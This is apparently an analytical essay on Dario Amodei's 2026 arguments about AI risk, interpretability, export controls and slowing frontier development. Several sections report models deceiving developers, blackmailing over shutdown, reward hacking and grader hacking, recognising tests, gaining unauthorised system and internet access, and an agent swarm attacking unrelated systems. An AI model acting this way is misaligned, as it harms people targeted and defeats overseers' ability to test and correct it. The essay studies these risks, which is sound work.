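### Between impossible and inevitable

Amodei gave his fullest argument about losing control of AI in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He asks readers to picture 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks these people would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. People disagree about whether AI systems would ever make that choice.

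Some people think AI models couldn't turn against humans, because developers train them to follow instructions. They compare the models to robot vacuum cleaners, which nobody expects to turn murderous because nothing would give them that impulse. Amodei believes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds this view. He rejects it because models have already flattered, deceived, blackmailed and cheated when their developers didn't want them to.

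Others think that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. They argue that a model trained on thousands of different tasks will learn that gaining power is generally a good strategy, and will then apply that lesson in the real world at humanity's expense. Amodei replies that this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof, and assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they first learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among them.

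His own position does not depend on a single account of how things go wrong. He argues that models develop strange behaviors for many reasons, and that some of these behaviors will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect to rebel. Another might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or that it is playing a video game and wins by defeating everyone else. Any of these could be catastrophic in a sufficiently capable model.

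This position is easier to defend than either extreme, partly because it claims less. Amodei says misalignment has a "measurable probability", but he does not measure it, and "some" behaviors could mean one in ten or one in a million. He cites experiments to try to show that the probability is not negligible.

### The experiments and the charge of entrapment

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic employees and undermined their instructions. In another, they told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

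In a third experiment, on reward hacking, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then behaved as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person" and became destructive in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help the researchers understand their environments. Under those instructions, cheating no longer implied that Claude had a bad character.

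Critics say that such tests entrap the model, and that researchers who build a situation in which blackmail is the obvious next move shouldn't be surprised to see it. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognize only in retrospect, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that such behavior can't arise naturally. But it doesn't establish how often the behavior will arise, and a staged shutdown is poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary office work.

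Later events gave him better evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models internet access. Anthropic blamed its operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The victims were real and nobody had planned the break-ins, so the objection that the evidence is artificial is much weaker here. However, a model that goes too far in completing its assignment is quite different from one with a hidden ambition to rule.

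Amodei also considers the objection that companies would catch a misaligned model in testing before they released it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during such tests that it was being tested. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said the model initially appeared to be 0% misaligned. Anthropic's researchers recorded its internal activity on two prompts, one saying that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activity, which seemed to stop it from treating the evaluation as a test. Amodei reports that a test model became more misaligned when researchers altered its beliefs in this way.

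This is the best single argument for his position, because a company that looked only at behavior would have believed the reassuring score.

### A constitution and a way to check it

Amodei's first defense is to train models better. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, the document of principles the company uses to train it. The constitution consists mostly of values and the reasons for them, with few specific rules, and encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical and balanced person. Amodei says it feels like a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child grows up. He reasons that if cheating can lead a model to adopt a villain's character, a detailed portrait of a good AI might lead it to adopt a good character.

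Interpretability is the way to check whether this has worked. A watch that keeps good time today can have a worn part that will fail next month, and a watchmaker finds that part by opening the case. Similarly, Anthropic could train Claude on the constitution, look inside for signs that it deceives or behaves differently when observed, change the training and look again. In principle, looking inside could also help predict what Claude would do in situations too dangerous or unusual to stage.

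In January 2026, Amodei was fairly optimistic that training a model's character would carry over to new situations, and thought Anthropic could feasibly get Claude to "almost never" violate the spirit of its constitution that year. The year went less well than he had hoped. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned cyber exploits against real people and attempts by AI systems to cover up forbidden actions. These setbacks make the constitution look less dependable and an independent check look more necessary.

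### What a 25% chance means

By June 2025, Axios was reporting that Amodei had put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. At an Axios conference on September 17, 2025, he was asked about his "p(doom)", the AI industry's name for such a probability. He said he hated the term, but that "there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). In June 2026, the Chinese site Huxiu summarized an interview in which he gave a 10–25% chance of civilizational collapse and said that Anthropic's measures could reduce the risk but not eliminate it (*Anthropic CEO阿莫代*, 2026).

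These forecasts differ slightly, because things could go very badly without everyone dying, for instance if a dictator used AI to take permanent control. The 2025 answer also leaves out mediocre outcomes, which suggests that Amodei was giving a rough impression.

His estimate is not unusual among people who worry about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Hubinger is mainly concerned about future systems. In November 2025, his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* called most current models "pretty well aligned".

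In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody can calculate the figure from thousands of earlier cases, as an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. Amodei's figure is a summary of his own judgment, and readers can probably learn little more from it than that he takes catastrophe seriously and thinks a good outcome is more likely.

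Amodei's later objection to the image of "grim cosmic dice" is compatible with his 25% estimate. Suppose the risk is 5% if companies and governments are careful and 45% if they are careless, and that each is equally likely. The overall risk is then 25%, but they can lower it by being careful. Still, he gave the number in 2025 without such conditions, so people understandably took it as a fixed probability.

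### Nanda's objection and Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. He accepts the intuition that a model can easily say what people want to hear, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. But he came to think that people were judging interpretability more leniently than behavioral tests. The best tools for undoing superposition still make errors, so if a search finds no sign of deception, the tool may have missed it.

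Behavioral methods also go beyond simple questioning. Developers can have a second model read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They can also ask many copies of a model the same questions and look for inconsistencies, or set up tempting opportunities to misbehave. Nanda would combine these methods with interpretability, which is likely to fail in different ways. He doubts that any combination will be highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough. He defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

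Amodei does not say that interpretability alone is enough, and he wants a scan with a "high probability" of finding a wide range of problems, which is a lower standard than 99.9%. He and Nanda differ mostly over how good the tools can become. Nanda allows that large numbers of AI researchers might improve the tools' prospects. Amodei's country of geniuses would supply those researchers, but they would also be the AIs that needed checking.

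In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on tasks that today's models make possible. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found them very useful for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools did better, such as a linear probe, a weighted sum of neuron outputs that signals one chosen concept. Nanda drew the same lesson from the Sonnet 4.5 case, where a single subtraction worked and years of reverse-engineering had contributed almost nothing.

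### The 2027 goal and the "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He personally bet that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI".

Anthropic has made progress toward the first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. This is like one person describing a painting over the phone while another tries to repaint it. If the copy matches, the description must have carried the important information. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed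 it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents investigating models with deliberately planted misalignment also did better when they used the method.

The descriptions can still mislead, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward honesty or clarity. So the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Researchers at Anthropic also still use sparse autoencoders to find features linked to worrying behavior, then monitor for those features elsewhere. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about uninteresting things such as grammar. In an early experiment on a small open model, researchers averaged the activity over each turn of a conversation. An AI judge preferred the resulting features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time,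 although they were worse at telling one turn from another (74% accuracy against 95%).

None of this reliably detects most problems. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considered unknown misalignment that was both severe and pervasive very unlikely, but acknowledged that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed and that misalignment confined to particular contexts might be harder to find than it expected. The Chinese news portal Sina reports in *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026) that Anthropic does not yet consider monitoring a model's internal activity reliable enough to be a main defense, though it can catch things that other monitoring misses.

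If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Anthropic will almost certainly miss its goal. If it means the end, Anthropic has about a year left and would need to progress much faster than in the past 20 months. Success would also be hard to confirm, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can partly get around this by planting a known number of flaws, but natural flaws may be harder to find.

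Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported a similar decline in how well it could monitor GPT-6 Astra. As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, methods that look inside them become more important.

This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Its main aim used to be to understand fully how models work by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of bad behavior, though it continues some basic research. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, so both teams now give less priority to the approach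 that Amodei found most promising in 2025.

He could still win his longer bet. Tools that translate a model's activity into words may be good enough without a map of every circuit, just as a doctor can find a brain tumor without a complete theory of the brain. But the bet runs until 2035, and Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive years before that. He has long wanted export controls on chips, partly to gain time for this research, and in April 2025 he doubted that companies could be persuaded to slow down for it.

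## 2026: from disclosure rules to a call to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that one company's refusal to build it would barely delay it. Even if every company in the democratic world slowed down, authoritarian governments would carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop. By September, however, he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

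In January he made two modest proposals. He wanted laws requiring developers of frontier models to disclose their safety practices and test results, and an end to US sales of advanced chips to China. He feared that heavier rules would target the wrong dangers and provoke a backlash, but accepted that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger rules. Anthropic had already supported two disclosure laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

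Amodei had more in mind than losing control of AI. He also feared what people might do with AI that followed their instructions perfectly.

### Biological weapons

Very few people who want to kill large numbers of strangers have the skill to make a biological weapon. People with that skill, such as virologists with PhDs, usually have careers to lose and no wish to kill anyone. There are exceptions, and Amodei mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, though it lacked the expertise to make the biological weapons it also attempted. Amodei worries that AI could guide an average person through such a project over weeks or months, which would give people who already want to kill the ability they have lacked.

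Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is evidence that models help, but Amodei does not give the starting likelihood, so readers can infer little about how likely an attack is. A tripled likelihood could be three in a million or three in ten, depending on where it started.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because of these results. These safeguards include a classifier, a separate system that detects and blocks dangerous answers. The classifier accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Any company could save that money by removing its classifier, so Amodei doubts that voluntary safeguards will last.

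The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few attackers would try, even if they could. The work would demand months of patience from people who are often disturbed and impulsive, and they might infect themselves. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he considers the rarity of the motive weak protection, since some terrorists do plan patiently, as the September 11 hijackers did, and the motive only has to arise once. His reply is convincing as a defense of safeguards that cost 5%, but it would be less so for far more expensive ones, because then it would matter a lot how rare the motive is.

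### Who might use AI to seize power

Amodei worries even more about governments and other powerful organizations. A dictator's power today is limited because it depends on soldiers, police and informers, some of whom will refuse an order. Armies of autonomous drones, AI that reads everybody's messages, and propaganda tailored to each person could remove that limit.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already operates a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but a government could get around some of these if it needed only a few people to operate its AI. Undemocratic countries with large datacenters come third, because their governments could seize the datacenters. Amodei admits that it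 is awkward for the head of an AI company to list AI companies fourth, but he does so because they could use their products to manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users.

He still wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and use it for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." That excludes mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He does not trust existing law to prevent such surveillance, because the American government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and could then use AI to identify who is loyal.

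Amodei finds fully autonomous weapons harder to judge, because a democracy under attack may need them. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In his June essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", he suggested giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch, and banning domestic use of the weapons.

The Pentagon tested these limits within weeks of the January essay. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Amodei had shown that he would give up business to keep his limits. But the Pentagon also had a reasonable point that a supplier should not decide what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do. Amodei's own ranking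 partly supports this, since he counts AI companies among the dangers. Limits written by Congress would address both concerns better than a clause in a contract, and several of his June proposals would put such limits into law.

### Chips and the lead over China

Amodei argues for export controls on the grounds that chips are the main bottleneck in building powerful AI. He says China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that someone will probably build powerful AI during those years. If the United States and its allies refuse to sell China chips or the machines that make them, he argues, democracies will keep a lead and can use part of it to build AI more carefully. With a two-year lead, for example, American companies could take an extra year to work on safety and still finish first, whereas with no lead the same delay would put them a year behind.

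This is how Amodei can oppose trade with China more than most people do and also be more willing to slow AI development. He acknowledges that the controls would gain only a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, have argued that strict export controls weaken the American position. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei the money and experience it needs to catch up. Developers elsewhere may then build on Chinese technology too. If the world keeps using American chips and software, the United States keeps the revenue and influence. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market.

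Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. He compares the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. If powerful AI is two or three years away, the computing power China has now matters more than Nvidia's market share in 2035. Huang and Sacks have a much better case if it is 15 years away, although Amodei says he would oppose the sales even then.

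In June he made the controls part of a larger plan for a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, use compatible safety tests, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that risks on this scale extend beyond the coalition's borders. The institute wants a United Nations process for verifying what countries do with frontier AI. Amodei's plan also has an internal tension, since a coalition formed partly to deny China chips will find it harder to persuade China that its safety proposals are sincere.

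### June: testing before release

Amodei had favored disclosure laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which tests would matter. This was also why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic had declined to release it publicly.

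Amodei now wanted the government to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would check for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if it found one of these risks unacceptable, and there would be protections against political favoritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organizations that the government licenses and inspects.

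Amodei thought even stronger rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. He asked for stronger rules about three months later.

### September: two reasons to slow down

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He uses "pacing" to mean continuing development but taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders to confirm it. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call, Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

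His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had warned that full recursive self-improvement might make it easier for people to lose control, because any weakness in how they monitor or shape one model would matter more if that model built the next. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In 2024 he had expected slow experiments and other outside limits to weaken this effect.

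According to Anthropic figures cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a typical engineer at the company produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code. These figures show that the work has changed, but they are a poor measure of how much faster research is going, because an engineer can produce more code without making proportionally more useful discoveries.

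The other reason was an incident involving agents from OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Citing an investigation that the evaluator METR published in August, Amodei describes a swarm of agents that acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". Without being asked, the agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to hack the grader, the system that scored their performance, which is an extreme form of reward hacking.

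Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is specific enough to check by September 2027, but it assumes that capability will grow much faster than alignment or computer security.

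Amodei said he had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need the government's help with some of this, since agreements between competitors to hold back products can violate antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to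 coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei had said in January that stronger evidence would call for stronger action, so in one way he was following his own rule. But his main argument against a slowdown then was that it would not work, because China would continue. Recursive self-improvement and the OpenAI incident make a slowdown more desirable, but they don't make China more likely to stop. To make a slowdown feasible, he still relies largely on the lead that export controls are supposed to provide.

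### November: five principles and a 14-day wait

On November 30, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organizations would test frontier models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
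- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

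The biggest change since June is that the government could also intervene before release. Unlike a passenger plane, which endangers the public only once it flies, the OpenAI agents did their damage without being a finished product on sale. A law covering only commercial releases would miss such cases, as well as any company that used an unreleased model to build the next one.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. He thinks states must be able to respond as they see fit, and that liability is vital but cannot ensure safety on its own. He also supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass, and accepts his argument that the United States has enough of an advantage over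 China to take reasonable precautions.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of the principles to itself. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also started working with embedded evaluators and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said that no security incident had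 prompted it.

Anthropic's own restriction is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step.

Critics have tried to work out how much time these measures buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project:

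| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it had in November. All these figures are medians from wide ranges and are very uncertain.

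Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because one company can lose a good part of its lead to a delay that does little to slow the field. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

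Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of Claude take Anthropic to the point where it can no longer stop its own AI, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, even if nothing else advances in the meantime. Häggström, a mathematician, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

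Judged by Anthropic's actions, the change since January is smaller than it first appears. Amodei wrote then that a "slight moderation" was possible, and a 14-day wait fits that description, though the law he wants would go considerably further.

### Verification, competitors and China

The plan relies on embedded evaluators to let outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether researchers were using a new model during its waiting period, which outsiders couldn't learn from the company's public statements. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can withdraw their access, and only a legal requirement would prevent that.

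Anthropic's commitments currently bind only Anthropic, but its competitors have taken some steps too. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the day of Amodei's November essay. The White House has also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the day before the essay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, which Amodei wants to limit.

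Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects that a company leading the race should not set its pace. Others go further, including Sacks, who in October 2025 accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes the rules to benefit itself. Scientific American reported similar suspicions after Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement within days of filing confidentially for a stock market listing. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". The listing on November 19 raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

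This worry has some merit, because if every company must wait the same number of days, the leader stays in the lead. But a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak federal law that overrides state laws and protects it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. The disclosure laws he supported also spare small companies. He replies more generally that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. His proposals would leave the decisions to public agencies, which partly answers Karpf, but Anthropic will have considerable influence over the thresholds if Congress starts from Anthropic's draft.

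China would be the hardest country to bring into a slowdown. Amodei welcomed an agreement between the American and Chinese governments to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline does not limit what either side builds. In January he was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he made an exception for biological weapons because even dictatorships do not want terrorists to have them. China might accept limits on recursive self-improvement out of similar self-interest, since a government that wants control has much to fear from AI it cannot control. Each country would still need to believe that the other was complying.

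Amodei still rejects a halt or a pause. He considers it infeasible, and he does not want to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first or to lose the benefits. He also believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop now, whatever its competitors do. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

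Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long it will take to make very advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a large difference, and a lead based on chips might last that long. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, so he thinks a slowdown without China would end before the work was done.
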